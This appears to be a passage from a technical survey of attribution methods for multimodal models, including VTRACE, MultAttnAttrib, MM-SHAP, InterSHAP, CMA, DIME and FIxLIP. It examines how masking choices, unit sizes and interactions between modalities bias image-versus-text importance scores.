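The number $\gamma$ can reduce the weight of longer paths, but Yuan and colleagues set it to 1 by default, so only the link strengths make a long path weaker. The formula on the right is exact because contributions run only forwards in the sequence, so no path can have $T$ links and $\widehat W^T=0$. Multiplying $I+\gamma\widehat W+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\widehat W^{T-1}$ by $I-\gamma\widehat W$ cancels the intermediate terms and leaves $I$, so the sum is the inverse of $I-\gamma\widehat W$.

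VTRACE then turns the table of pairs into one score per token. Let $\mathcal A$ be the output tokens that the user wants to explain, which can be the final answer or the whole response. The score of token $r$ is

$$u_r=\Bigl(1+\sum_{i<r}R_{ir}\Bigr)\sum_{j\in\mathcal A}R_{rj}.$$

The right-hand sum is the total flow from $r$ to the chosen output. The bracket adds what reaches $r$ from earlier tokens, so a token also gets credit for paths that pass through it. In the prompts that Yuan and colleagues used, the question comes after the image, and its tokens can absorb visual information. If a question word sends 0.3 to the answer and receives a total of 1 from the patches before it, its score doubles to 0.6. Part of that score comes from visual information that passes through the word, and the patches also get credit for those paths.

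Counting all paths moves credit a long way back. With direct links only, Yuan and colleagues found that 22% of a generated token's credit fell on the token just before it, and 58% on the previous 20 tokens. With all paths, the preceding token kept 5%, and 75% came from more than 20 positions back. The image's part of the answer's credit rose as well:

| Paths counted | Credit on the image |
|---|---|
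| direct links | 0.7% |
| up to two links | 1.6% |
| up to eight links | 6.2% |
| all | 8.5% |

Some of this rise could come from the image's position, because an early token has more possible paths to the answer than a late one. If every link in a sequence of ten tokens had a strength of 1, the first token would reach the last by 256 paths, and the ninth would reach it by one. Yuan and colleagues checked the longer paths by ranking patches and question words in separate lists and running deletion and insertion tests on each. Both rankings improved, which supports the order within each modality. The tests do not show that 8.5% is the right share for the image, and in most cases VTRACE does not keep that share.

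Yuan and colleagues note that because VTRACE relies on written reasoning, it can miss an important region if the response does not clearly reflect it. In a question about which snooker ball is closest to a man, its top patches covered the balls on the table but also much of the dark background. It did better when the model had to calculate the perimeter of a parallelogram. VTRACE's top patches covered the labels "23 ft" and "16 ft", which the model had quoted in its reasoning, while IFR's top patches lay mostly along the border of the image.

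### Calibrating with three masked runs

The third stage sets the balance between image and text, and here VTRACE goes back to masking. It keeps the model's response $y$ fixed and measures how far its log-probability drops when padding replaces the image tokens $\mathcal I$, the text tokens $\mathcal T$, or both:

$$D_{\mathcal S}=\log p(y\mid X)-\log p(y\mid \text{input with }\mathcal S\text{ masked}).$$

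Suppose the drop is 3 for the image, 4 for the text and 6 for both. The separate drops sum to 7, one more than the joint drop, because the response depends partly on the combination of image and text. The Shapley value for two players takes half of that extra point from each:

$$\phi_{\mathcal I}=\tfrac12(D_{\mathcal I}+D_{\mathcal I\cup\mathcal T}-D_{\mathcal T})=\tfrac12(3+6-4)=2.5,$$

$$\phi_{\mathcal T}=\tfrac12(D_{\mathcal T}+D_{\mathcal I\cup\mathcal T}-D_{\mathcal I})=\tfrac12(4+6-3)=3.5.$$

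The image's share is thus $2.5/6$, or about 42%. Now suppose that after the second stage the image scores sum to 2 and the text scores to 8, which gives the image only 20%. VTRACE leaves the text scores alone and multiplies every image score by

$$\lambda=\frac{\phi_{\mathcal I}}{\phi_{\mathcal T}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{j\in\mathcal T}u_j}{\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}u_i}=\frac{2.5}{3.5}\cdot\frac{8}{2}\approx2.86 .$$

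The image total rises to about 5.71, which is 42% of the new sum. With two patches and three words, the list might change like this:

| Unit | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word A | 5.0 | 1 | 5.0 | 1 |
| word B | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| patch A | 1.2 | 3 | 3.4 | 2 |
| word C | 1.0 | 4 | 1.0 | 5 |
| patch B | 0.8 | 5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Both patches move above word B, but patch A still ranks above patch B and the words keep their order, because VTRACE multiplies all the image scores by the same positive number. If the internal signals rank the background above the officer's cap, calibration moves both up and the background still ranks higher. Calibration can correct only the totals, so in Yuan and colleagues' tests it helped the joint ranking and left the image-only results unchanged.

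VTRACE uses the model's internal signals to rank inputs within each modality, and masking to set the scale between image and text. As usual with masking, that scale depends on what replaces the masked input. Yuan and colleagues calibrate with the same padding vector for both modalities, but padding may be less typical of the model's input when it replaces a picture than when it replaces a word. Their deletion and insertion tests blur the image instead, so the calibration measures the effect of a different intervention from the one in the tests.

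Another mismatch arises when the user wants to explain only the final answer. The path scores then refer to the answer, but the masked runs still measure the likelihood of the entire response. A model might describe a picture at length and then choose an option largely from the wording of the question. Masking the image would make the description much less likely, so calibration would raise the image scores even though the choice depended largely on the question.

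VTRACE skips calibration if either modality's Shapley value, or either modality's sum of token scores, is zero or negative. This can happen when the image makes the response less likely. For example, if masking the image raises the log-probability by 1 ($D_{\mathcal I}=-1$), masking the text lowers it by 5, and masking both lowers it by 4, the image's Shapley value is −1. No positive factor could produce a negative share, so VTRACE returns the uncalibrated scores, and with the totals from the earlier example, the image keeps its 20%. Calibration shrinks the image scores almost to nothing when the image's Shapley value is slightly above zero, but the scores return at full size when it is slightly below. Two nearly identical inputs could therefore produce very different lists, so a reader needs to know whether calibration took place.

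Calibration requires only three extra forward passes. VTRACE builds its table of direct links once for the whole response, while AttnLRP runs a backward pass for every output token it explains. VTRACE took a median of 0.26 seconds to explain a full response, compared with 0.24 seconds for a single part of it.

### Separate thresholds for document evidence

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) uses internal signals to find the passage or picture in a long document that supports a given answer to a question, so that a system can cite it. This requires a decision about each source but not necessarily a ranking, so the method handles the scales differently.

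The method begins by choosing attention heads. It uses 90 labelled examples and runs the model twice on each, once with the original document and once with the evidence replaced by material from another document. A good head pays much more attention to the evidence positions $G$ in the original:

$$\text{effect of a head}=\operatorname{mean}_q\bigl[A_q^{\text{original}}(G)-A_q^{\text{replaced}}(G)\bigr],$$

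where $q$ runs over the words of the question and the answer. The method also reduces the score of any head that spreads its attention evenly. The paper calls this procedure causal mediation analysis. It does change the input and observe the result, but the result is a change in attention, so it doesn't show that a head altered the answer.

The choice of heads can favour one modality. Of the 1,536 heads in Qwen3-VL-30B, some of the best for finding text are among the worst for finding images. When the researchers ranked the heads separately for each modality, the two top-20 sets had an overlap of 0.38 (shared heads divided by distinct heads across the two sets). The final method ranks the heads on examples that include both kinds of evidence.

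A single forward pass then gives the average attention of the chosen heads to every position. A picture's score is the mean over its tokens, and a passage's score is the mean over a sliding window of text. Means depend on the size of the unit. If a picture with 400 tokens and a passage with 40 tokens each receive a fifth of the attention, the picture scores 0.0005 and the passage 0.005. The method next rescales all the scores in the document together, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1:

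$$v\leftarrow\frac{v-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}} .$$

This leaves the joint order unchanged, and the passage still scores far above the picture. The method corrects for this afterwards by applying separate thresholds to pictures and passages. Each threshold is the value that gives the best F1 score (a combined measure of how many citations are right and how much of the evidence they include) for its modality on the labelled examples. With thresholds of, say, 0.5 for pictures and 0.7 for passages, the method cites a picture that scores 0.55 and rejects a passage that scores 0.60, even though the passage ranks higher in the joint order.

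If nothing passes its threshold, the method cites the highest-scoring source of either kind, which would bring back the direct comparison that the thresholds avoid. As the algorithm is written, this should almost never happen, because the joint rescaling gives the top source a score of 1, which passes any threshold up to 1. The method will therefore cite something even if the document contains no evidence for the answer.

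VTRACE and MultAttnAttrib both correct the balance between modalities with a small number of values. VTRACE computes a new factor for every input from the model's response and needs no labels. MultAttnAttrib fixes its two thresholds in advance from labelled examples, so it cannot adapt them to a document in which the model relies on the text more than usual. A multimodal language model wrote these examples and the test questions from selected passages and pictures. On 608 test questions, *MULTATTNATTRIB* reports F1 scores of 0.60 for text evidence, 0.78 for images and 0.58 for both together. Asking the same model to name its sources gave 0.49, 0.62 and 0.49, and took about seven times as long. These scores measure whether the method finds the source used to write the question. A model that could already answer without the document, or took the answer from another page, could still attend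 to that source, and the citation would count as correct.

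## When a ranking leans towards one modality, is that the model or the method?

Two studies of hateful-meme classifiers reached opposite conclusions about whether the image or the text matters more. The memes are pictures with words printed on them, and sometimes only the combination is hateful. *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* (Hee, Lee and Chong, 2022) found more weight on the image, while *Text or Image?* (Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues, 2024) found far more on the text.

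Hee and colleagues computed gradients for the text and image inputs, divided them by their magnitude, and summed them within each modality. Over 500 memes, VisualBERT averaged 7.7 for the image and 3.0 for the text. Each image had 100 detected regions, while the text averaged about 14 words. They suggest that the models may rely more on the modality with more features, but summing over more units could produce the same result. Dividing by the number of units gives about 0.08 per region and 0.21 per word, so an average word had more weight than an average region.

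They also don't specify which magnitude they divided by. If they used the Euclidean norm of each modality's list of gradients, the sum for that modality cannot exceed the square root of its number of units. That limit is 10 for 100 regions and 3.7 for 14 words, so a model with equal gradients everywhere would appear to favour the image by almost three to one.

Aggarwal and colleagues applied MM-SHAP to a model that processes text and image in separate networks and joins the results at the end. The text's average share was 0.83. When they retrained the model with a machine-written caption of the picture added to the meme's text, the share fell to 0.52, even though the model now had more text. They think the caption directs the model to matching content in the image.

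Adding the caption also changed the image patches, because their procedure cuts the image into $\lceil\sqrt n\,\rceil^2$ patches for a text of $n$ tokens. A meme with 14 tokens has 16 patches, and a ten-token caption raises that to 25. The fall from 0.83 to 0.52 could therefore come from the retrained model, the finer grid or both. Their printed algorithm also sums signed Shapley values, whereas MM-SHAP sums absolute ones. With signed values, a text total of 0.5 and an image total of −0.1 would give the text a share of 125%.

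The two studies used different models and only partly the same data, so their contradictory results don't come from a controlled comparison. Aggarwal and colleagues also have separate evidence that text mattered more to their classifiers. They made harmless versions of 100 hateful memes about well-known people by changing either the text or the person in the picture. The classifier trained on Facebook's meme collection had an F1 score of 0.75 when the text had changed and 0.43 when the picture had changed. For the classifier trained on memes about Covid-19 and US politics, the scores were almost the same, at 0.45 and 0.42.

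### Testing methods on models with a known answer

Hasić and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They paired pictures of coloured digits with text records that contained an unrelated number. They trained one classifier to report the digit in the picture and another to report the number in the text, so the correct modality was clear in advance. The table gives the average image share over 100 inputs per classifier:

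| Method | Classifier that needs the image | Classifier that needs the text |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 84% | 77% |
| KernelSHAP | 63% | 52% |
| MM-SHAP | 45% | 35% |
| InterSHAP | 91% | 2% |
| CMA | 88% | 5% |

Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient, gave most of the credit to the image, while MM-SHAP gave most of it to the text. This was true for both classifiers. MM-SHAP picked the right modality for 97% of inputs when the classifier needed the text, but for only 28% when it needed the image. In the meme studies, gradients also favoured the image and Shapley values favoured the text. This suggests that the lean may come from the method, although the gradient methods were not identical.

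MM-SHAP's image share was still ten percentage points higher for the classifier that needed the image. Its shares can therefore provide some information about the difference between two models even when the shares themselves are wrong. Sampling error, which inflates absolute values, may explain part of that error.

InterSHAP and CMA did much better. Both score whole modalities and the interaction between them, so the number of patches and words doesn't directly affect their results. CMA is Hasić and colleagues' own method, but InterSHAP, an earlier method, was just as accurate in this test.

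### Cutting one region into four

Suppose an image region has a score of 0.6 and two words have scores of 0.3 and 0.1, so the region ranks first. If we cut the region into four patches that contribute equally, each patch scores 0.15 and the first word now ranks highest, although the model is the same and the image still has 60% of the total.

Whether the image as a whole still comes out ahead depends on how we add up the scores:

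| Measure | Image as one region | Image as four patches | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Group norm | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

With the mean or the group norm, cutting up the region puts the text ahead. (LEMON corrects its group penalty for the number of units, but the modality score in its display is an uncorrected group norm.)

The mean shows how much a typical unit contributes, but it is a poor guide to the modality as a whole. Pollard and Wray gave VideoLLaMA2 16 frames of each video and LongVA 128. On EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person videos, the video's share of the total was almost the same for the two models, at 0.11 and 0.12. When they compared averages per unit, its share was 0.30 for VideoLLaMA2 and 0.07 for LongVA. Most of that gap probably comes from dividing LongVA's video total by eight times as many frames.

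The sum stayed at 0.60 only because the four patch scores added up to the score of the region. Shapley values do not guarantee this when units work together. Suppose that a model's output rises from 0 to 1 only if a region and a word are both visible. Each gets one half. Now cut the region into four patches:

- If the model needs all four patches and the word, the five units are equally necessary and get one fifth each. The image's share rises from 50% to 80%.
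- If the word and any one patch are enough, the word gets credit in every order except those where it comes first. It therefore scores four fifths, and the image's share falls to 20%.

MM-SHAP uses similar numbers of patches and tokens, but this does not make one patch equivalent to one word.

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) corrects for size in another way. It tests 13 attribution methods on models that read documents, and ranks units from all modalities together. Each unit's score is the sum of the attributions to the numbers that represent it, multiplied by the size of the smallest unit and divided by its own size. Here, a one-token word is a vector of 768 numbers, and a patch of 16 × 16 pixels with three colour channels also has 768. Both keep their full sum, while a three-token word keeps a third of its sum.

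The correction stops large units from ranking high merely because they contain more numbers, but it can also hide part of a real contribution. If a three-token word adds 0.6 to the output according to Integrated Gradients, its corrected score is 0.2. Saifullah and colleagues use the uncorrected scores when they check whether a method's attributions add up to the change in output.

### Each replacement asks a different question

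A masking score compares the original input with a changed one, so its meaning depends on the change. In the bad-breath example, someone could hide the mouth or the word "breath" in several ways:

| Replacement | What the model receives | What the change in score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Blur over the mouth | rough colour and brightness | the effect of visual detail |
| Grey or black over the mouth | a blank area | the effect of everything visible there, plus any effect of the blank area |
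| Padding token for "breath" | a position with no word | the effect of the word, plus any effect of an unusual sentence |
| Generated alternative, such as a closed mouth | different but plausible content | the effect of this content compared with that alternative |

If a method blurs image regions but removes words completely, the image can look less important because blurring removes only detail. VTRACE's calibration avoids this particular mismatch by using padding for both modalities.

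Blank images also differ from one another. Many models normalise each pixel by subtracting an average colour and dividing by a standard deviation. Setting pixels to zero makes them black before this step but the average colour after it. After normalisation, black is $-\text{mean}/\text{std}$ in each colour channel. *Mask What Matters* (2026) gives this formula and compares several fills in work on reducing invented objects in models' answers.

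A replacement can do so much damage itself that the score barely reflects the content it replaced. *OmniTrace* (2026), which traces generated answers back to their sources in the input, tested two ways of hiding a text passage. Replacing all the passage's tokens with the same average vector lowered the log-probability of the response by 1.70 per token, whichever passage was hidden, making each response token about 5.5 times less likely. Using blank tokens instead lowered it by 0.03 per token, making each response token about 3% less likely.

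For video and audio, the average vector and the empty replacement gave similar results. Using the average vector for every modality would therefore have inflated the scores for text, even though it might seem the most consistent choice.

The choice of how to alter the image does not always matter much. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) altered images to find which generated tokens depended on them, and used the results in training. Noise, blur and a completely grey image led to final model scores of 56.5%, 56.4% and 56.4%. Blacking out random patches did only slightly better. However, these figures measure the trained model's performance, so the dependence scores could have differed more.

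Saifullah and colleagues propose choosing the replacements that harm the model's performance least. They list several candidates for each modality and try every combination, randomly replacing 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the units. They then score each candidate by averaging the model's performance over all combinations that include it. For LayoutLMv3, which uses text, layout and image, this favoured a mask token for text and an average image for the picture. For token positions, a vector of zeros did less harm than padding.

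The reasoning is that all the candidate replacements remove information, so any extra harm probably comes from inputs unlike anything in the training data. This is sensible if the candidates remove the same amount of information. Otherwise, the procedure favours whichever leaves the most behind, such as a weak blur. Choosing the least harmful replacement in each modality also does not ensure that the remaining harm is equal across modalities.

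CMA searches for a generated image and text, similar to the originals, that together change the model's prediction. It then restores the original image, the original text or both. In one of Hasić and colleagues' examples, removing a hospital marker from an X-ray changed the prediction from "abnormal" to "normal". The result shows how the input differs from a similar one with a different prediction, which is easier to interpret than the effect of a black rectangle.

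The search can also bias the ranking towards one modality. CMA uses the classifier's scores to propose and select changes to the text, but only to select changes to the image. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that this can affect which alternatives it finds. If CMA finds an alternative by changing only the image, the text gets a score of zero because it is identical in all the comparisons, even though the model may have relied on it.

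### Evidence that models favour text

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, studied attention in models that combine text with images, video, audio, time series or graphs. Their Modality Dominance Index compares the average attention on a text token with the average on any other input token:

$$\text{MDI}=\frac{A_T/|\mathcal T|}{A_O/|\mathcal O|}.$$

Here $A_T$ and $A_O$ are the total attention on text and on the other modality, and $|\mathcal T|$ and $|\mathcal O|$ are the numbers of tokens. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that filters out questions answerable from the text alone, the index was 33 in the last two layers, so an average text token received far more attention than an average image token. But there were 3,584 image tokens and only about 119 text tokens, and the image received 54% of the total attention. The same attention weights therefore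 rank text above the image by mean attention per token but below it by total attention.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the non-text tokens ten times without adding any content. For a graph model, the index rose from 0.20 to 1.35, so the apparent preference switched from the graph to the text. This resembles the example of cutting up a region, except that repeating tokens also changes the model's input. If the total attention on each modality had stayed the same, the index would have risen tenfold. It rose by factors of about 4.6 to 7.5 in the three models tested, so the total attention on the non-text tokens must have grown relative to that on the text.

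Removing image tokens had the opposite effect. When Wu and colleagues dropped 90% of them in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the index fell from 15.6 to about 3.5, whether they chose the tokens at random or kept the most informative ones. Accuracy was 33.2% with the full image, 33.7% with the best selection and 30.3% with random choice. The index was therefore nearly the same whether or not the remaining tokens preserved what the model needed.

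Wu and colleagues then tested whether images receive less attention when they aren't needed to answer the question. They divided MMMU-Pro questions into five equal groups by their index in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and compared accuracy with and without the image. The image helped most in the group with the highest index, where its tokens received the least attention relative to the text. Accuracy there was 30% with the image and 10% without it. In the group with the lowest index, accuracy was 15% with the image and 20% without it.

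Wu and colleagues interpret this as the model neglecting images when they matter most. But a gain of 20 percentage points means that the model used the image on those questions, despite the low attention per token. The result is also a reason not to treat the index as a measure of reliance. They describe the index as a diagnostic statistic, not a causal measure, and urge caution because this test covers one model and one benchmark.

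Pollard and Wray's tests of video models provide more direct evidence because they removed whole parts of the input. On EgoSchema, the four newer models in the study answered 38% to 46% of questions correctly without the video, where guessing would give 20%. The models could therefore answer many questions from the wording alone, but they also used the video, which raised accuracy by another 10 to 26 percentage points.

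They also tried to make the models rely less on the answer options by adding wrong options from other questions. As the number of extra options grew from 5 to 20, the average contribution of an answer word fell, and those of video frames and question words rose. Part of this change could come from averaging over more answer words. With ten extra options, the accuracy VideoLLaMA3 lost when the video was removed grew from 26 to 40 percentage points on EgoSchema, but shrank from 20 to 15 on LVBench, a set of questions about very long videos.

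The balance can also change with the input. Hasić and colleagues applied CMA to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash on 47 dermatology cases, each with a photograph and a written description. The text's average share rose from 30% in the cases with the shortest descriptions to 53% in those with the longest, while the image's fell from 42% to 16%. CMA treats the whole description as one unit, so the extra words did not create extra scores. More likely, the longer descriptions contained more useful information, although they also gave CMA more text to change.

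Equal shares are a poor target because it may be appropriate for a model to rely on one modality. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, which traces predictions to training examples, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave image and text tokens equal total weight in one part of the calculation. Removing the 200 highest-ranked internal features lowered caption quality by 77.8% with this correction and by 91.3% without it. Balancing the modalities at a later step hardly changed the rankings, and Yao and colleagues conclude that unequal token counts do not by themselves mean that the results are biased.

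### Checks that separate the two causes

To find out how much of a leaning comes from the choice of units, one can keep the model and inputs fixed and divide the image into, say, 16, then 36, then 64 patches. Summing the patch scores over the same larger regions makes the results comparable. If the image's share rises from 40% to 60% as the grid gets finer, the grid accounts for the increase. Finer grids also need more masked runs to keep sampling error from raising the image's share.

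The choice of which tokens count as text needs the same check, because instructions and formatting can add to the text's total. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* leaves the prompt's template and special tokens unchanged in the reference input for Integrated Gradients, so these tokens score zero and the text's total comes only from what the user wrote.

Changing what replaces the hidden content tests a different part of the method. A region's rank above a word is better supported if it holds with blur, grey and a generated alternative than if it holds only with grey. It also helps to hide random regions and passages of the same size, as *OmniTrace* does for text. If hiding a random passage affects the output as much as hiding the highest-ranked one, the score mostly measures damage from the replacement.

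Masking a whole modality measures its effect on the model regardless of how many units it is divided into. In Pollard and Wray's results for LLaVA-Video on EgoSchema, the video and the question each had 15% of the total attribution. Removing the video lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points, while removing the question raised it by 4, which is two questions out of 50. The model needed the video much more than the question to answer correctly, even though their attribution shares were equal.

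This check requires the model's output with both modalities, with each alone, and with neither, because removing one modality at a time from the full input misses cases where either is enough on its own. The result still depends on what replaces the missing modality, so it helps to repeat the check with an unrelated image or text instead of a blank. The check can correct only the total attribution for each modality. Whether a particular region should rank above a particular word still depends on how finely the image and text are divided.

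## Can one list show what image and text do together?

A list that gives each unit one score can't show the interaction between image and text, which is the part of the output that their separate effects don't account for, because an interaction belongs to at least two units. The interaction is 1 when a model needs both the image and the text and −1 when it can answer from either one, but in both cases the image and the text each get a Shapley value of one half.

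The interaction still affects the scores in the list. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) shows that a unit's Shapley value is its effect alone plus half each of its interactions with other units. In the bad-breath example, the mouth alone raises the score by 20 points and "breath" alone by 10, but together they raise it by 60, so their interaction is 30. The interaction between the mouth and the hair is 6.

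| Unit | Effect alone | Half of interactions within the image | Half of interactions between image and text | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouth | 20 | 3 | 15 | 38 |
| "breath" | 10 | – | 15 | 25 |
| hair | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A different model, in which the three units independently added 38, 25 and 3 points, would produce the same list. With the word hidden, that model would score 41, while the original falls to 26. The calibration in VTRACE, by Yuan and colleagues, has the same effect on whole modalities. It splits their joint contribution equally, and the final ranking doesn't show how large that contribution was.

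### DIME separates the two parts first

DIME, by Lyu and colleagues, splits the model's output before explaining it:

$$f(a,b)=s(a)+t(b)+h(a,b).$$

Here $a$ is the image and $b$ is the text. The first two terms are what they contribute separately, and $h$ is the interaction, which must average to zero over all images and over all texts. To estimate the separate part, DIME pairs the image with texts from other examples and the text with images from other examples:

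$$s(a)+t(b)=\bar f(a,\cdot)+\bar f(\cdot,b)-\bar f(\cdot,\cdot).$$

The bar marks an average over the inputs shown as dots. Suppose the output is 10 for one photograph paired with its own question and 2 for every other pairing. With many examples, all three averages are close to 2, so the separate part is about 2 and the interaction is about 8. The sample includes the example that DIME is explaining, which raises the averages when the sample is small. The estimated interaction would be about 6.5 with ten examples and only 2 with two.

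DIME then runs LIME on each part, one modality at a time. This gives four explanations: the separate effects of the image units and of the words, and the role of each in their interaction. In one case, LXMERT correctly answers "glass" when asked what a table is made of. Plain LIME highlights parts of the table and a glass bottle. In DIME's explanation of the separate effects, the bottle, a wine glass and the table all support the answer, while its explanation of the interaction highlights only the table.

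Lyu and colleagues tested DIME on synthetic data with a known answer. Each example has two lists of ten random numbers, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the label depends on the sum of all twenty numbers plus the dot product of the lists. The separate effect of the first list's $i$-th number is therefore $d_{1i}$, and its part in the interaction is $d_{1i}d_{2i}$. They trained a small network on this task and measured how well the explanations correlated with the true values over 1,000 examples:

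| Explanation | Correlation with separate effects | Correlation with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| DIME, separate part | 0.98 | about 0 |
| DIME, interaction part | about 0 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Plain LIME | 0.68–0.70 | 0.63–0.65 |

Plain LIME's weaker correlations can be explained by its estimating the sum of two terms. With the second list fixed, hiding a number from the first removes $d_{1i}+d_{1i}d_{2i}$. The two terms are equally variable and uncorrelated, so even a perfect estimate of their sum would correlate at only about 0.71 with either one. LIME came close to that limit. A joint list of Shapley values would also mix the two terms, as $d_{1i}+\tfrac12 d_{1i}d_{2i}$.

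Lyu and colleagues swapped the questions paired with real images and checked which explanations changed. For LXMERT, the image explanation changed by a cosine distance of 0.001 for the separate part and 0.808 for the interaction. The small change for the separate part follows almost directly from the method, because DIME computes that part by averaging over questions. It shows that the calculation works as designed, but not that the explanation is faithful to the model.

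With 100 examples and 1,000 LIME masks, DIME would need 10 million model runs if it recomputed every average for each mask. Lyu and colleagues instead store the outputs for all 10,000 image-text pairings in a table and recompute only the row or column that a mask changes, which takes 100,000 further runs for each modality.

### One number for the whole input

InterSHAP reports how much of a model's behaviour comes from interactions between modalities. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, treat each modality as one player. With only an image and a text, their formula for one input reduces to

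$$\text{InterSHAP}=\frac{|\Delta|}{|v(I)-v(\varnothing)|+|v(T)-v(\varnothing)|+|\Delta|},$$

where $\Delta$ is the interaction. The bad-breath example gets $30/(26+10+30)$, or 45%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of modalities, but not with the number of patches or words, so an image and a text need only four kinds of input.

InterSHAP uses absolute values, so it doesn't show the sign of the interaction. It is 100% if the model needs both inputs and 33% if either is enough, but a model in which the two inputs partly reinforce each other could also score 33%. The signed $\Delta$ distinguishes these cases, so it is the better number to print beside a list.

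Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on synthetic data built with the XOR function, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The InterSHAP score was 99.7% when the answer required both modalities and 0% when one modality held all the information. For trained networks, the corresponding scores were 98.0% and 0.2%. When both modalities held the same information, the score for a trained network was 38.6%, not far from the 33% that the formula gives if either modality alone is enough.

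They also computed a single score for a whole dataset by averaging the signed terms over all examples before taking absolute values. A low score can hide strong interactions in a few cases. For a network that identified blood cells from RNA and protein data, the score was only 1.9%. But for one rare cell type (97 of the 7,132 cells), the interaction accounted for 0.45 of the 0.52 rise in predicted probability.

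Small samples make the InterSHAP score unreliable. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the score to check a training method meant to strengthen interactions. It rose from 5.8% to 7.3% on UR-FUNNY, a collection of clips for detecting humour. On test sets of 686 and 138 examples, the estimates varied too much to compare training methods.

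### Scores for pairs of patches and words

*MultiSHAP* gives every combination of an image patch $i$ and a word $j$ its own score. It hides a random set of the other units and computes

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S),$$

where $S$ contains the other visible units. The average over many such sets is the pair's entry in a table with one row per patch and one column per word. A positive entry means that the patch and the word add more together than separately. A negative entry means that they conflict or that they supply the same evidence, and the number alone doesn't tell which.

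In one example, a model correctly answers "no" to "Are both dogs white?" about a picture of a white dog and a brown dog. The word "white" has negative interactions with the white dog. *MultiSHAP* interprets this as the model filtering out misleading evidence. A simpler explanation is that the scores explain the answer "no", and a white dog is evidence against that answer.

*MultiSHAP* also summarises each table by its synergy ratio, the sum of the positive entries divided by the sum of all absolute values. The average was between 0.52 and 0.56 on all four datasets. Random positive and negative errors of equal size would give 0.50, so these averages are weak evidence of how the models combine image and text. Individual ratios didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The dog question had a ratio of 0.41, while a wrong answer about the colour of a bottle top had 0.62.

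The number of model runs grows with the product of the numbers of masks, patches and words. For 128 masks, 49 patches and 8 words, that product is about 50,000. An explanation with 128 masks took 70 seconds on a laptop.

FIxLIP, from Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, reduces this cost for models like CLIP. It extends the linear surrogate with a term for every pair of units:

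$$\hat v(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}.$$

Here $M$ is the set of visible units. FIxLIP fits the formula to masks in which each unit is visible with probability $p$. The resulting pair scores are weighted Banzhaf interactions, which resemble Shapley interactions but weight the masks differently. A higher $p$ keeps more of the input visible, so the masked inputs look more like those the model was trained on.

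A user who wants a list can still get one, because unit $i$'s score in the list is $e_i+p\sum_j e_{ij}$. In the bad-breath example, the list depends on $p$ as follows:

| Unit | $p$ near 0 | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.7$ | $p$ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouth | 20 | 38 | 45.2 | 56 |
| "breath" | 10 | 25 | 31 | 40 |
| hair | 0 | 3 | 4.2 | 6 |

At 0.5 the list matches the Shapley values, and near 1 it matches the drops from removing one unit at a time. The pair scores determine all of these lists but can't be recovered from any one of them.

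FIxLIP saves time because CLIP encodes images and texts independently. A thousand masked images and a thousand masked texts take 2,000 encoder runs, and comparing every image with every text then gives a million similarity scores. This made the model computations more than 20 times faster, and the whole procedure about five times faster. This shortcut doesn't work for models that mix image and text before the final step.

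To test the pair scores, Baniecki and colleagues combined four pictures in a grid and named up to four of the objects in the text. They measured how much of the explanation correctly linked each word to its object's part of the grid, where random scores would get 0.25. With four objects, FIxLIP scored 0.85 at $p=0.7$, and a list of Shapley values scored 0.37. A list cannot link a particular word to a particular patch, so the test mainly confirms this limitation rather than comparing two ways of measuring the same thing.

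Pair scores aren't enough on their own. XCLIP, which computes only the interactions between image and text, did even better in the grid test, scoring 0.92. But it did poorly in deletion and insertion tests, probably because it omits the separate effects of units and the interactions within each modality.

### Generated alternatives as the reference

All these interaction scores depend on what replaces the hidden input. CMA (Counterfactual Modality Attribution), the method of Hasić and colleagues, uses realistic alternatives, which come from diffusion models (models that generate images or text by removing noise step by step). CMA measures the log-odds of the original prediction for all four combinations of original and edited inputs. With invented numbers, they might be:

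| Image | Text | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 5 |
| original | edited | 3 |
| edited | original | −2 |
| edited | edited | −3 |

Restoring only the image raises the log-odds from −3 to 3, so the image term is 6. Restoring only the text raises them to −2, so the text term is 1. The interaction is $5-3-(-2)+(-3)=1$, and the three terms add up to the full rise of 8. CMA reports each term's share of the summed absolute values, here 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%.

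The interaction between image and text can be a large part of the result. In the dermatology cases that Hasić and colleagues gave Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, it averaged 28% to 38% of the result, depending on the length of the written description.

They then tested whether CMA could find planted shortcuts. They trained classifiers on pictures of digits with a marker in the corner or a "Site:" line in the accompanying text, and on chest X-rays with a hospital label. They tested CMA only on inputs where the real evidence contradicted the shortcut and the classifier followed the shortcut.

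CMA's three terms changed sharply when a shortcut was present. The average image share for the digits rose from 40% to 75% with the marker, and the text share rose from 41% to 73% with the "Site:" line. For the X-rays, the largest share was the text's (72%) without the shortcut and the image's (78%) with it.

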